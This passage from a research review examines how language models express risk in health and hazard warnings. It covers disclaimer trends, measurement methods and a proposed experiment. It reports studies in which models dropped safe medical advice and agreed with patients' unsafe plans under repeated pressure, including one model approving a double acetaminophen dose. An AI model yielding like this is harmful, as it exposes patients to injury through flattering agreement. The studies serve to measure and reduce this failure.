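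Calibration varied between the six settings, but Cerda-Mardini and colleagues found no systematic effect of the stakes. However, they compared calibration scores, which could miss a consistent shift in wording. A model could describe every flood with a word one step milder than it used for an equally likely aurora, keep the words in the right order, and get the same score for both. The result for GPT-5.4 is clearer because it used one word for each likelihood and the setting hardly affected its scores. High stakes apparently didn't make its wording stronger or milder.

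High stakes can also affect whether a model gives a number. *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities* (Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker, 2025) tested four chatbots in March 2025 with questions from imaginary patients about what ten words, such as "rare" and "common", meant. The questions varied in the severity of the condition and in whether the patient sounded anxious. The table shows how often the chatbots answered without giving a number.

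| Chatbot | All questions | Severe condition | Anxious patient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT-4o | 93.5% | 98.2% | 98.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 93.0% | 95.2% | 94.2% |
| Grok 2.0 | 76.1% | 86.5% | 91.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30.9% | 38.5% | 42.8% |

The odds that an answer contained no number were 3.25 times as high with greater severity and 4.63 times as high with anxious wording. Answers to anxious patients were also 69% longer. Leaving out the number doesn't necessarily weaken a warning, since people often take words like "rare" to mean a higher chance than the official definition specifies.

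In a second experiment, the researchers told the chatbots to give a single percentage. They compared the answers for mild conditions and calm patients with the average from human studies and with the European Commission's guideline for describing side effects.

| Word | People | European Commission | Average of the four chatbots | Lowest and highest chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rare | 10.0% | 0.01–0.1% | 4.2% | 1.6–6.0% |
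| Uncommon | 17.6% | 0.1–1% | 11.8% | 9.5–15.0% |
| Common | 58.7% | 1–10% | 36.2% | 16.5–65.5% |
| Possible | 43.3% | No definition | 30.0% | 13.8–55.5% |
| Likely | 71.9% | No definition | 69.1% | 66.8–74.2% |

When a European leaflet describes nausea as a "common" side effect, it means that at most 10% of patients get it. Gemini's estimate for "common" was 65.5%, close to the public's 58.7%. Jackson and colleagues conclude that the chatbots interpret such words more like the public than like regulators, but for "common", Claude's estimate of 16.5% and Grok's of 24.5% were closer to the official limit.

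The four chatbots gave "possible" a lower average probability than people did, whereas the 19 models tested by Petridis and colleagues gave it a higher one. The two studies used different models and human benchmarks, and only one mentioned a medical condition. The results therefore don't yet support a general claim that models read "possible" as stronger or weaker than people do.

Severity or anxious wording significantly changed the percentage for 33 of the 40 combinations of chatbot and word. That count includes both increases and decreases, so it doesn't show whether the chatbots, like people, tend to give a word a higher percentage when the outcome is worse.

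### From single words to whole answers

A forced choice shows how a model behaves when probability is the only thing it has to express. In ordinary writing, the model can also give the number, use a vaguer word or leave the risk out. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues' word list didn't include "may", "can" or "possible", which are common in warnings. GPT-5.4 could therefore score almost perfectly on their likelihood test and still turn a known 1% risk into "may cause liver damage" when summarising a leaflet. A poor score is more informative, because a model that can't match 85% with a strong word when told to is unlikely to do it in the middle of a long answer.

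*The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* (2026) measured hedging in ordinary prose. Models advised patients who had unruptured brain aneurysms (weak spots in arteries that may burst) and feared either a rupture or the treatment. GPT-5.4 used 1.35 hedges per 100 words when patients feared the treatment and 1.03 when they feared a rupture. Its answers averaged about 98 words, so patients who feared a rupture got about one fewer hedge in every three answers. The counts don't show whether the difference was in hedges about the danger of a rupture, the danger of surgery or the recommendation itself.

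None of these tests compares a tuned model with its own base or SFT version. Petridis and colleagues suggest that models learn the order of probability words from their original training text, without further alignment. Consistent with this, Belem, Kelly and colleagues found no similar tasks in the public instruction and preference datasets they considered. GPT-2's failure is weak evidence against that suggestion, because the model was tiny by current standards and took a different test.

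Olmo 3 7B would be a good candidate for a direct comparison because its developer has published versions from several training stages. Researchers could give each version the same simulated floods and cancer risks and check whether the word choices change after preference tuning. They could include even the base model by using software that restricts answers to the listed words.

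## Warnings in health advice from deployed systems

Patients use finished products, not the matched model versions compared in experiments. Researchers and journalists have tested some of these products on health questions, but they often looked for disclaimers about the AI's limits rather than warnings about hazards.

### The decline in medical disclaimers

In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) asked 17 language models 500 medical questions based on common internet searches. The questions covered symptoms, emergencies, medication safety, mental health and test results. The researchers asked each model every question three times between February and April 2025, then grouped the answers by the model's release year.

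| Release year | Models tested | Answers with a disclaimer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | 1 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 3 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 9 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 4 | 0.97% |

They defined a disclaimer as an explicit statement that the model is not a medical professional and that its answer does not replace professional advice. They searched for phrases such as "I am an AI" and also reviewed answers by hand. Advice to see a doctor did not count. Consider two invented answers to a question about combining medicines:

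- "These two drugs can cause dangerous bleeding. Don't take them together, and call your pharmacist today."
- "I am an AI and not qualified to give medical advice, but most people take both without any trouble."

The disclaimer rate fell from 26.3% to 0.97%, so newer models rarely mentioned their own limits. They may have warned about hazards or sent people to a doctor just as often as before, because an answer can contain a warning without a disclaimer.

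The yearly averages also make the decline look smoother than it was. The 2022 figure comes entirely from GPT-3.5 Turbo, which put a disclaimer in 80.7% of its answers about mental health but in only 0.3% of those about medication safety and drug interactions, where the rate could hardly fall further. In 2024, Gemini 1.5 Flash included disclaimers in 57.2% of its answers. If that year's average weighted each model equally, the other eight averaged only about 1.3%, so most of them had already nearly stopped including disclaimers. The researchers estimated a fall of 8.1 percentage points a year by fitting a straight line to the four averages, and a different choice of models could have changed that estimate considerably.

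They also tested models that accept images, using 500 mammograms, 500 chest X-rays and 500 pictures of skin conditions, with questions such as "What does my mammogram mean?" They report that disclaimers fell from 19.6% of answers for 2023 models to 1.05% for 2025 models. The second figure doesn't fit their results for the individual 2025 models:

| Model | Mammograms | Chest X-rays | Skin images |
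| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0% | 0% | 3.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 26.9% | 68.8% | 26.0% |

The simple average of these rates is about 10%, ten times the reported figure. Three companies' models had almost stopped giving disclaimers about images, while Google's still gave them often. The drop was especially fast at OpenAI. The May 2024 version of GPT-4o gave a disclaimer for 11.7% of mammograms, the August version for 1.7% and the November version for none.

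Models that still gave disclaimers gave significantly more of them for high-risk images, such as malignant skin conditions and X-rays with pneumonia, than for low-risk ones. GPT-4 Turbo included one for 34% of all mammograms but for 52% of those in the most suspicious category. A disclaimer could thus have given a patient a faint signal that something was wrong, though saying directly that the image looked suspicious would have been far more useful.

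### Newer models

Ceron, Baumann and colleagues (2026) used a broader definition of caution in *WILDSEEK*, a study of models from 2026. They collected 3,077 questions from people's real conversations with chatbots. About a quarter concerned health, including one from someone allergic to azithromycin who asked whether they could take amoxicillin. The rest covered subjects such as money, law and religion.

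The researchers tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, and used GPT-5.4 mini to judge whether answers that gave guidance included appropriate disclaimers and referrals to professionals. On average, 14.3% of these answers failed, the highest failure rate among the six fairness and safety criteria the judge assessed. The rate was 7.3% for factual questions and 21.3% for questions that called for advice or judgement. Letting the models search the web lowered the overall rate only from about 16% to 14%.

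A failure rate of 14% doesn't mean that disclaimers recovered after 2025, because Ceron and colleagues' criterion counts referrals such as "ask your doctor", which Sharma and colleagues deliberately left out. A model could pass most of the time even if it almost never described itself as an AI. Newer models may have replaced statements about themselves with advice to see a professional, but neither study tested this. The 14% also covers all subjects, so the rate for health alone could be higher or lower.

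### Where Google puts its disclaimer

An answer can contain a disclaimer that few people see. In February 2026, the Guardian reported that when people searched Google for medical advice, the AI Overview, an AI-written summary displayed above the search results, initially showed no disclaimer. They had to click "Show more" and read to the end of the additional text to find, in smaller, lighter type, advice to consult a professional and the statement "AI responses may include mistakes." The Irish Examiner carried the same report under the title *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*.

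A spokesperson for the company disputed none of this, but said that the summaries do encourage people to seek medical advice and often mention medical attention in the text itself "when appropriate".

The Guardian criticized the placement of a standard disclaimer, while Google defended the advice in its summaries. A summary that told someone with chest pain to call an ambulance would be a good warning even if the disclaimer stayed hidden. Settling the dispute would require counting how often the visible part of the summaries tells people to seek care when they need it. The report has no such count, and Google's statement that its summaries do so "frequently" is too vague to check.

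Sharma told the newspaper that a summary at the top of the page can reassure people enough that they stop searching and never click "Show more". Pat Pataranutaporn, a researcher at MIT, said that disclaimers disrupt automatic trust and prompt people to read more critically. Both explanations are plausible, but they are expert opinions, not results from an experiment with searchers. Google later removed AI Overviews from some medical searches.

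Google chose where to put the disclaimer and could move it to the top without retraining the model. A researcher who collected the full text of each summary would count the disclaimer even though many searchers never see it.

### Cautious wording and permission to go ahead

Sharma and colleagues asked each question without any follow-up, but real patients sometimes argue, especially when the answer is inconvenient. *MedPRESS* (Joy and Farhan, 2026) tested whether models would stick to safe advice under this pressure. Joy and Farhan wrote 600 conversations in which a patient holds an unsafe belief, for example that they can ignore a symptom or take a medicine inappropriately. The patient sends five messages, each more insistent than the last. A physician reviewed the safe advice for every case.

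The researchers ran the conversations on 20 models, with four prompts. Another model, Qwen3 32B, classified each answer as safe, agreeing with the unsafe belief, or ambiguous.

| Message | What the patient does | Answers that agreed with the unsafe belief |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Asks the question | 5.9% |
| 2 | Cites personal experience | 58.5% |
| 3 | Cites friends or family | 39.0% |
| 4 | Cites articles, videos or posts | 73.4% |
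| 5 | Demands agreement | 75.7% |

The models usually gave safe advice at first, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain most of the later failures. More than half of the conversations first went wrong at the second message, when the patient said little more than that they had done the same thing before without harm.

The apparent improvement at the third message is misleading, because 46.3% of the answers there were ambiguous. These answers often acknowledged a risk without clearly telling the patient that the plan was unsafe. The models did make their warnings vaguer, but in response to an insistent patient.

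In one conversation, a patient wanted to take two products that both contained acetaminophen (paracetamol), which can seriously damage the liver in large doses. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, gave safe advice three times but then agreed after the patient cited outside evidence, even though its prompt included an instruction not to give in to the user in this way.

Joy and Farhan found that many unsafe answers still contained warnings or recommended professional care. The models mentioned the risk, then gave conditional permission, dosing advice or reasons to wait. Two invented replies to the acetaminophen patient illustrate the problem:

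- "No. Both products contain acetaminophen, and together they could damage your liver."
- "Too much acetaminophen can damage your liver, so it's best to check with a pharmacist. If you've taken both before without problems, another dose tonight should be fine. Stop if you feel sick."

A program that counted warning phrases would score the second reply higher, because it names the same hazard as the first and adds a referral and an instruction to stop. But the second reply also tells the patient to go ahead, and its condition offers no protection because the patient has already said they took both products without problems. Comparing hedges would also miss this, since the important difference is between "no" and "should be fine".

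Results were worst in conversations about symptoms that needed medical care, where 55.5% of answers agreed with the patient. In these cases a safe answer must urgently tell the patient to seek care, even though the patient is arguing against it.

These percentages don't estimate how often real patients get dangerous advice. The patient's messages were fixed in advance, so the patient kept arguing however good the previous answer was, while real people might accept the advice or give up. The judge also counted an answer as unsafe if it mixed caution with practical support for the unsafe belief. Two people who labelled 500 of the answers largely agreed with the judge, but all of those answers came from one model.

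Most of the models were open, and many were small. GPT-5.4 mini did best, with unsafe agreement in 21.9% of its answers, but it still agreed unsafely at least once in half of its conversations. DeepSeek V4 Flash, the other model that Joy and Farhan class as proprietary, did so in 66.1% of its answers. The study left out larger commercial models because of cost and access, and they might do better.

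Telling models not to be sycophantic reduced unsafe agreement from 58.0% to 43.9% when the prompt was otherwise the same. Medical training helped in one family of models. Google's MedGemma 27B agreed in 47.6% of its answers, compared with 61.4% for the general Gemma 3 27B. Neither comparison isolates the effect of preference tuning, because the first changed only the prompt and the second compared finished models. However, the rapid change after the second message resembles the effect in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, where training after the base stage made models more likely to agree with a stated opinion.

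### The case for fewer disclaimers

The decline in disclaimers could be an improvement, because newer models are often more accurate and a general statement that the AI can't help with medical questions may be less true than it was in 2022. In Sharma and colleagues' image tests, more accurate models tended to give fewer disclaimers, with a correlation of −0.64. The correlation was −0.70 for mammograms alone, but weaker and not statistically significant for skin images and chest X-rays.

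This doesn't show that developers removed disclaimers because the models had become accurate. Newer models differed in many ways, so accuracy and disclaimers could have changed for separate reasons. Sharma and colleagues fairly object that even a highly accurate model can't replace professional advice, but a disclaimer on every answer doesn't help a patient find the few that are wrong.

People may also stop reading a disclaimer that appears everywhere. Sherman Kent similarly warned intelligence analysts not to use "possible" for unimportant events. "AI responses may include mistakes" applies equally to answers about vitamins and about chest pain, so it gives readers no reason to be more careful with the answer about chest pain. A long disclaimer can also push a specific warning further down the page.

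Sharma and colleagues partly accept this point. They want a disclaimer in every medical answer, but they also want its wording to depend on how serious the case is and how likely the user is to misunderstand. The second recommendation is easier to defend. Including a disclaimer in every answer, or in none, doesn't help readers tell dangerous cases from safe ones. For that, the model has to be more cautious in the dangerous cases.

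Developers publish some of their thinking on when a model should raise concerns. OpenAI has revised its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave, twice since the summer. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) records that the August version added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The October version removed most of the detailed guidance on style. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German article, adds that style should now depend more on users' preferences.

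Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage relevant to warnings. When users may have overlooked a consequence, the model "can surface these considerations and help the user reflect", but it should not treat its prediction of what they will eventually decide as their decision, because that risks paternalism. Mowshowitz summarises OpenAI's position as letting people make their own mistakes after a warning. He contrasts the Spec's rules of action with Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, which emphasises character and virtue. That approach presumably gives the model more discretion over caveats.

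The passage in the Spec supports specific warnings more than standard disclaimers, and it doesn't support the answers that failed in MedPRESS. A model can respect a patient's choice without calling it safe, for example by writing, "It's your choice, but I think this could damage your liver."

The guidance and the benchmark might conflict when a patient has firmly decided to take both products and the model explains which symptoms mean that they should go to hospital. The MedPRESS judge could mark this explanation as practical support for an unsafe plan, although it might prevent a death. Whether the answer is good depends on whether it still advises against the plan, and a researcher would need to read the whole reply to check.

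Models also do not always follow published guidance. KIberblick quotes OpenAI's admission that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

### Why the trend can't be assigned to preference tuning

Disclaimer counts may have fallen because raters disliked disclaimers and preference tuning removed them, but developers could also have produced the same decline by removing disclaimers from the example answers used in supervised fine-tuning. Sharma and colleagues say that they could not determine which design changes were responsible, because the companies don't disclose how these features work.

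Even comparing the three versions of GPT-4o doesn't isolate the effect of preference tuning, because each version could have differed from the last in several kinds of training at once. These versions are more alike than GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.5, since they shared a name and appeared within about six months of each other.

Company policy makes it harder to tell whether preference tuning itself weakens warnings. Developers can instruct raters to mark down needless caveats, then train a model on the ratings. Preference tuning would then remove disclaimers because of the policy, and could restore them if the policy changed. Policies may serve the company as well as the user. OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec listed protecting the company from "legal and reputational harm" among its goals. If a company came to see less legal risk in medical answers, it might drop disclaimers whatever raters thought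 of them.

A deployed model's answers can change without further training, because developers can edit the system prompt, the instructions they supply to the model along with the user's messages. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a January 2026 update, headed "Personality System Prompt Update", that made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational. Users could also adjust the warmth of the replies in a menu. Someone who compared health answers from December and February might have attributed a change in tone to tuning when OpenAI had changed only the system prompt.

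Different users can also get different versions on the same day. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI made GPT-6 in ChatGPT more concise and less flattering for people on its free and cheapest plans, but did not change the main GPT-6 model for Plus and Pro subscribers. Shorter answers might leave out a warning, while less flattery might make the model firmer with an insistent patient. Releasebot's copy of the announcement includes no measurements of either effect.

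Sharma and colleagues avoided part of this problem by using the APIs, which other companies' software uses to connect to a model, so changes to the ChatGPT app's instructions probably don't explain their results. But patients using the app may have seen something different, and the researchers recommend comparing the app with the APIs.

Outsiders also can't tell whether the loss of disclaimers has hurt anyone. Menczer (2026) points out in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* that when AI health guidance causes harm, no record exists outside the platform and users have no way to report it. Independent researchers can't find out how many people decided not to see a doctor after reading an answer, even though they can count the warning phrases in it.

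## How warning strength could be measured

Researchers can compare the strength of warnings in two texts with word lists, trained classifiers, language models that act as judges, or human readers. The first three mostly measure how certain a text sounds, which is only part of warning strength.

| Instrument | What it detects well | What it tends to miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Word list | Added or deleted hedges and boosters | Doubt in other words, severity, urgency, order |
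| Trained classifier | Doubt expressed without listed words | Added certainty in a sentence that already sounds certain |
| Model judge comparing two texts | Small changes in either direction | One changed word in a fluent rewrite, unless the prompt asks about it |
| Human readers | Perceived probability, severity and intended action | Small differences, unless there are many readers |

### Word lists

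A typical scoring rule comes from van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, who applied it to models' explanations of moral verdicts:

score = (boosters − hedges) / words × 100

The hedges include "may", "could" and "likely", and the boosters include "clearly" and "definitely". The rule skips a word if "not" or a similar negation appears within the three words before it, so "not clearly" doesn't count as a booster.

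The invented liver warning given at the start contains no listed words and scores 0. The version with "may" has one hedge in 22 words and scores −4.5. The other four weakened versions also score 0, including the one with the instruction to call a doctor "when convenient", so the rule detects one of the five changes.

It also can't rank hedges. "Will likely damage the liver" and "may damage the liver" each contain one, although most readers would take "likely" to mean a much higher chance. In *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied how clinicians edited notes that AI systems had drafted from conversations with patients. Three reviewers labelled 386 terms as adding uncertainty, 46 as adding certainty and 104 as neutral. When clinicians replaced one listed term with another, the most common swap was "likely"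 to "possibly", which happened 71 times. This swap scores zero if both words count as one step towards uncertainty, as they presumably do. The list also contains "if" and "or", so both would count as hedges in the plain instruction "If your skin or eyes turn yellow".

Length can distort the counts too. In the passages that clinicians reworded, the number of hedges rose from 6,990 to 10,381, but nearly all of the increase came from longer text. The average length grew from 3.8 words per section to 5.45, while the rate of hedging only rose from about 2.9 per 100 words to 3.0. The researchers concluded from the counts that the edits leaned towards uncertainty. Preference tuning often changes the length of answers, so it would be easy to make the same mistake when studying its effects.

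A list of hedging words that works for one subject may fail for another. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had considered counting "reasonable", "understandable" and "valid" as hedges, but they checked 200 uses and found that none expressed doubt. A list for drug leaflets would need a similar check, since "may" in "you may take this with food" gives permission rather than expressing doubt.

Lists can also cover instructions. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) scores medical answers partly by phrases such as "stop" and "go to the emergency room", which it treats as risky if the advice is wrong. These phrases could also help check whether a rewritten warning still includes instructions. A program that searches for them would have to handle negation, because "no need to go to the emergency room" contains one of the listed phrases.

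### Why older classifiers saturated

A classifier learns from people's ratings and doesn't depend on a fixed list. In *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications*, Pei and Jurgens (2021) asked trained annotators to rate scientific findings by how certain they sounded. The number of hedges correlated with the ratings at only 0.55. A sentence can express strong doubt without a hedge, as in "Further research is necessary to understand whether this is a causal relationship." Pei and Jurgens also trained SciBERT, a small language model for scientific text, to predict the ratings. Its predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.63 on the full test set and 0.57 on randomly sampled findings.

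*Measuring and Analyzing Subjective Uncertainty in Scientific Communications* (Shao and Sourati, 2025) compared five methods of measuring uncertainty on 949 labelled sentences. A version of SciBERT did best, beating both a list of 540 hedges and GPT-4, which had scored each sentence from 1 to 100 in 2023. But only 50 of the sentences were labelled "certain", so the test mostly measured how well each method recognised doubt.

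Belem and colleagues had models make small edits to scientific sentences, some to raise the certainty and others to lower it. They found that classifiers were much worse at recognising the increases. For example, one of Pei and Jurgens's classifiers gave a sentence beginning "These findings suggested" a score of 0.997, and a score of 0.999 when it said "strongly support" instead.

These scores are the classifier's probability that a sentence belongs in the "certain" category, not a measure of how strongly the sentence makes its claim. Once that probability is close to 1, a stronger sentence can't score much higher, an effect researchers call saturation. Belem and colleagues suspect that the training data also had too little information about words like "strongly".

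Each sentence's score was the probability of "certain" minus the probability of "uncertain", so an edit could change it by at most 2. With the classifier for certainty about probability, the median change was −1.93 after edits that lowered certainty and close to 0 after edits that raised it. With a classifier trained on newer ratings, the corresponding medians were −1.03 and 0.04.

This could seriously distort the results of a study of preference tuning. If tuning added hedges to 20 warnings and boosters to 20 others, a saturated classifier would detect mainly the hedges, and the warnings would appear to have become vaguer. Saturation might also have affected Pei and Jurgens's finding that news reports sound less certain than the abstracts they describe. However, that finding came from their classifier for whole sentences, and Belem and colleagues tested only their classifiers for separate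 aspects of certainty.

Training on more varied text may help. In *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024) used 800 texts that included newspaper comments, Reddit debates and arguments by language models. Their method had less than half the mean squared error of earlier methods. None of their five sources consisted of hazard warnings. The method also still scores each text separately, so it would need its own test on small changes.

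Shao and Sourati found that averaging sentence scores across an abstract hid the few uncertain sentences, so they used the lowest score instead. Likewise, softening the only warning in a 20-sentence health answer would barely change the average. A researcher would need to find the warning first and score it separately.

### Judges that compare two texts

Belem and colleagues used GPT-5.4 mini as the judge for their rewriting results. They showed it each pair as Text A and Text B, and it chose from five answers, from "Clearly A" to "Clearly B". They ran each comparison twice with the order reversed, and counted it as a tie if the two answers favoured different texts. This happened in 7% to 18% of comparisons on the science tasks, depending on the task and the model that wrote the rewrite.

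In an early test with 100 pairs of each kind, the judge correctly identified 99 of the edits that lowered certainty and 91 of those that raised it. It did worse on edits meant to leave certainty unchanged. It rated 62 of these as ties, gave inconsistent answers on 25, and reported a change in the other 13. Some of those 13 may have been real changes, since the researchers often disagreed about such pairs. Even so, comparisons of models that use a judge should include pairs with unchanged certainty to estimate how often the judge reports a change when there is none.

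The researchers also checked the judge against people. They recruited 138 adults in the United States, all with degrees, and kept answers from 129 after quality checks. Each person compared 20 of the 240 pairs, which gave about 11 opinions per pair. Agreement was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

They then measured how well each person's answers matched the average of the others' answers. The rank correlation was 0.34 for the average person and 0.47 for the judge. The judge's correlation was 0.16 higher than the best older classifier's (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.25).

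Averaging many opinions removes much of the noise in individual answers, so a judge can do better than the average person without being very accurate. A correlation of 0.47 is useful for comparing models over hundreds of sentences, but not for deciding whether the warnings in a single leaflet have become weaker. The participants had also passed a screening test by agreeing with the majority on at least four of five examples, so the general public might agree even less. All the pairs were scientific findings, so the judge's accuracy on medical warnings is untested.

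The choice of measurement method can reverse a result. By the judge's scores, Llama 3.3 lowered the certainty of X-ray sentences more often than it raised it. When Belem and colleagues scored Llama's paraphrases with the best older classifier, 11.8% came out more certain and only 1.2% less certain. The judge is probably more reliable, given its results on science, but it is still unclear whether Llama tends to raise or lower certainty in medical text.

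### A changed word in a fluent rewrite

Developers often use a looser check, asking a model whether a rewrite keeps the meaning of the original. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, tested such checks in November with 80 short passages. Each contained one planted change, such as "often" to "always", "may" to "will", or "roughly 1.5 percent" to "exactly 1.5 percent". Four models judged every passage under three conditions:

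1. The planted change was the only difference from the original.
2. Gemma 4 had also reworded the surrounding sentences, but kept the changed sentence exactly as it was.
3. The judge saw the same rewrite with a short checklist covering facts, qualifications, negation, possibility, frequency, scope and cause.

A correct judge would reject the passage every time. The table shows how often each one approved it.

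| Judge | Change alone | Change in a rewrite | Rewrite with checklist |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16% | 78% | 1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 45% | 79% | 24% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1% | 35% | 0% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0% | 23% | 0% |

On passages with usable answers in both conditions, rewriting raised false approvals by 23 to 60 percentage points, and the checklist cut them by 24 to 76 points. The judges sometimes identified the change but still approved the passage. DeepSeek rejected "We always mistake familiarity for understanding" when the only change was from "often" to "always". It approved the rewrite containing the same sentence, calling the change a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift".

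A review of 24 rewrites found that 20 may also have changed the meaning in another way. This makes the approvals in the second condition look worse, because the judges had more reasons to reject those passages. It also makes the checklist harder to evaluate, because a judge might have rejected a passage for another error.

The audit didn't include full rewrites that kept the meaning. Its only acceptable versions changed nothing but the heading, and GLM wrongly rejected about 10% of these when it used the checklist. A judge that rejected every rewrite would have got a perfect score on the planted changes. Only three of the eight comparisons met the criteria Kaliutau had set for complete data and reliable controls, although every effect kept its direction whatever the missing answers might have been.

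For warnings, the checklist would also need to cover severity, urgency and what the reader should do. It mentions possibility and frequency, but without these additions a judge might still approve a smooth rewrite that changes "immediately" to "when convenient".

### What readers can add

Readers can respond to every part of a warning, including where it appears in a long answer. They can also say what they would do if a model left the warning out, in which case a judge would have no warning to compare.

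A warning can change people's answers to one question but not to another. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) tested messages about the risks of using language models for health information. The messages lowered people's trust in the models but didn't make them more confident about deciding when to rely on one. Written comments also revealed misunderstandings that a rating scale would have missed. One participant thought that a privacy example showed an AI "able to pull a real person's medical records".

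The main difficulty is the number of readers required. Wintle and colleagues found a standard deviation of 21 points for "unlikely". With that much variation, detecting a 10-point difference between two versions of a warning would take about 70 readers per version, and a 5-point difference about 280. Both figures assume an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Also, readers can only report what they intend to do, and some who say they would call a doctor won't.

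### A proposed experiment

The following design is a proposal. It would test whether preference tuning changes the strength of warnings, using readers as the main instrument.

1. **Write warnings with known content.** Each would have a stated probability (1%, 10%, 40% or 80%), a mild or serious harm, and an instruction to act at once or at the next appointment. Those options give 16 combinations, and using five subjects, such as medicines and floods, would give 80 warnings.
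2. **Add reassurances as controls.** These would also have known probabilities, as in "About 95 in 100 patients can take these two medicines together without problems."
3. **Use three versions of one model.** The base, SFT and preference-tuned versions would rewrite the same texts and answer questions based on the same facts. All three would get a few worked examples, because a base model may not follow a bare instruction. The comparison between the SFT and tuned versions would isolate preference tuning.
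4. **Match the length.** The main analysis would compare outputs with nearly the same number of words. A second analysis would use the natural lengths, because tuning might weaken a warning by burying it in a longer answer.
5. **Show the outputs to blind readers.** Readers wouldn't know which version had written a text, and nobody would see two versions of the same warning. They would estimate how many people out of 100 would be harmed, rate the severity, and write down what they would do and when.

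The reassurances are necessary because a model that sounds more certain about everything would also make its warnings sound stronger. Readers' estimates of the risk can separate the two effects:

| Effect of tuning | Perceived risk after a warning | Perceived risk after a reassurance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More certain about everything | Rises | Falls |
| Less certain about everything | Falls | Rises |
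| More cautious | Rises | Rises |
| More reassuring | Falls | Falls |

If W is the change in perceived risk for warnings and R is the change for reassurances, two simple formulas summarise the pattern:

change in caution = (W + R) / 2

change in certainty = (W − R) / 2

If W is +0.6 and R is −0.4, the change in caution is only 0.1, while the change in certainty is 0.5. A study without reassurances would report the whole 0.6 as stronger warnings. The formulas assume that a general rise in certainty affects both kinds of text equally, which may not be true, so researchers should also report W and R separately.

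Existing studies cover parts of this design. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues combined known probabilities with high and low stakes, and used ten wordings of the instructions so that the results wouldn't depend on one prompt. They didn't use readers or compare training stages. Two studies did compare SFT models with preference-tuned ones, but Leng and colleagues measured stated confidence and Krasitskii and colleagues measured emotional tone. Belem and colleagues used blinded readers but studied finished models.

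### Scoring the result

Suppose that readers of the SFT model's warning give a median probability of harm of 70%, and readers of the tuned model's version give 45%. These numbers are invented. One way to score the change is in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

- Before tuning: ln(0.70 / 0.30) = 0.85
- After tuning: ln(0.45 / 0.55) = −0.20
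- Change: −0.20 − 0.85 = −1.05

The odds of harm, as readers understand them, have fallen by about two-thirds. Log-odds are useful because many warnings concern small risks. A fall from 2% to 1% is only one percentage point, but it halves the risk and changes the log-odds by −0.70.

The facts given to the model determine whether the change is harmful. The tuned model has weakened the warning if the true probability was 70%, but has corrected an exaggeration if it was 45%.

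If readers rate the severity at 80 out of 100 both before and after tuning, averaging probability and severity into one score gives 75 before and 62.5 after. The average would fall by the same amount if the probability had stayed at 70% and the severity had dropped from 80 to 55. The average therefore doesn't show whether a developer needs to restore the odds or a word like "serious".

A total can also hide the change completely. The tuned version might put the instruction in bold, so that more readers say they would call a doctor that day:

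| Measure | SFT model | Tuned model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median probability of harm | 70 | 45 |
| Severity out of 100 | 80 | 80 |
| Percentage who would call a doctor that day | 60 | 85 |
| Average | 70 | 70 |

Judging by the average, tuning seems to have had no effect, even though readers now think the harm is much less likely and more of them plan to act. Someone deciding whether to start the drug would be worse informed, but someone whose eyes had already turned yellow might be safer.

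## Ways to keep a warning's strength

A developer whose model weakens warnings can change the prompt, the training or the finished output. None of the experiments on these methods used hazard warnings, so their results show only what happens to certainty or tone in other kinds of text.

| Where the method acts | Method | What researchers tested it on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt | Instructions to preserve certainty | Rewritten scientific findings |
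| Reward model | Removing the bias against hedges | Scores for answers to questions |
| Training | Rewarding confidence only in good answers | Answers to questions |
| Training | A weaker penalty on emotional words | Summaries of posts and news |
| Training | Teaching hedges that match the model's confidence | Answers to questions |
| Finished output | Rewriting with hedges from a rated list | Answers to questions |
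| Finished output | Numbers beside words, checks against the source | Forecasts, passages with planted changes |

### Instructions in the prompt

Belem and colleagues added three instructions, one at a time, to their prompts for rewriting scientific findings. They told the model to keep the meaning, then to add nothing unsupported, and then not to change how certain the text was. With all three instructions, the share of rewrites that changed certainty fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news sentences. The news task may have improved more because its original prompt didn't include an instruction to keep the meaning.

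The third instruction mainly affected the direction of the errors. The share of paraphrases that raised certainty fell from 26.7% to 24.6% with the first two instructions and to 19.4% with the third. With the third, about as many paraphrases lowered certainty as raised it. That removes the bias from the average, but about 40% of paraphrases still changed the certainty, and a patient who reads only one leaflet could get one of them.

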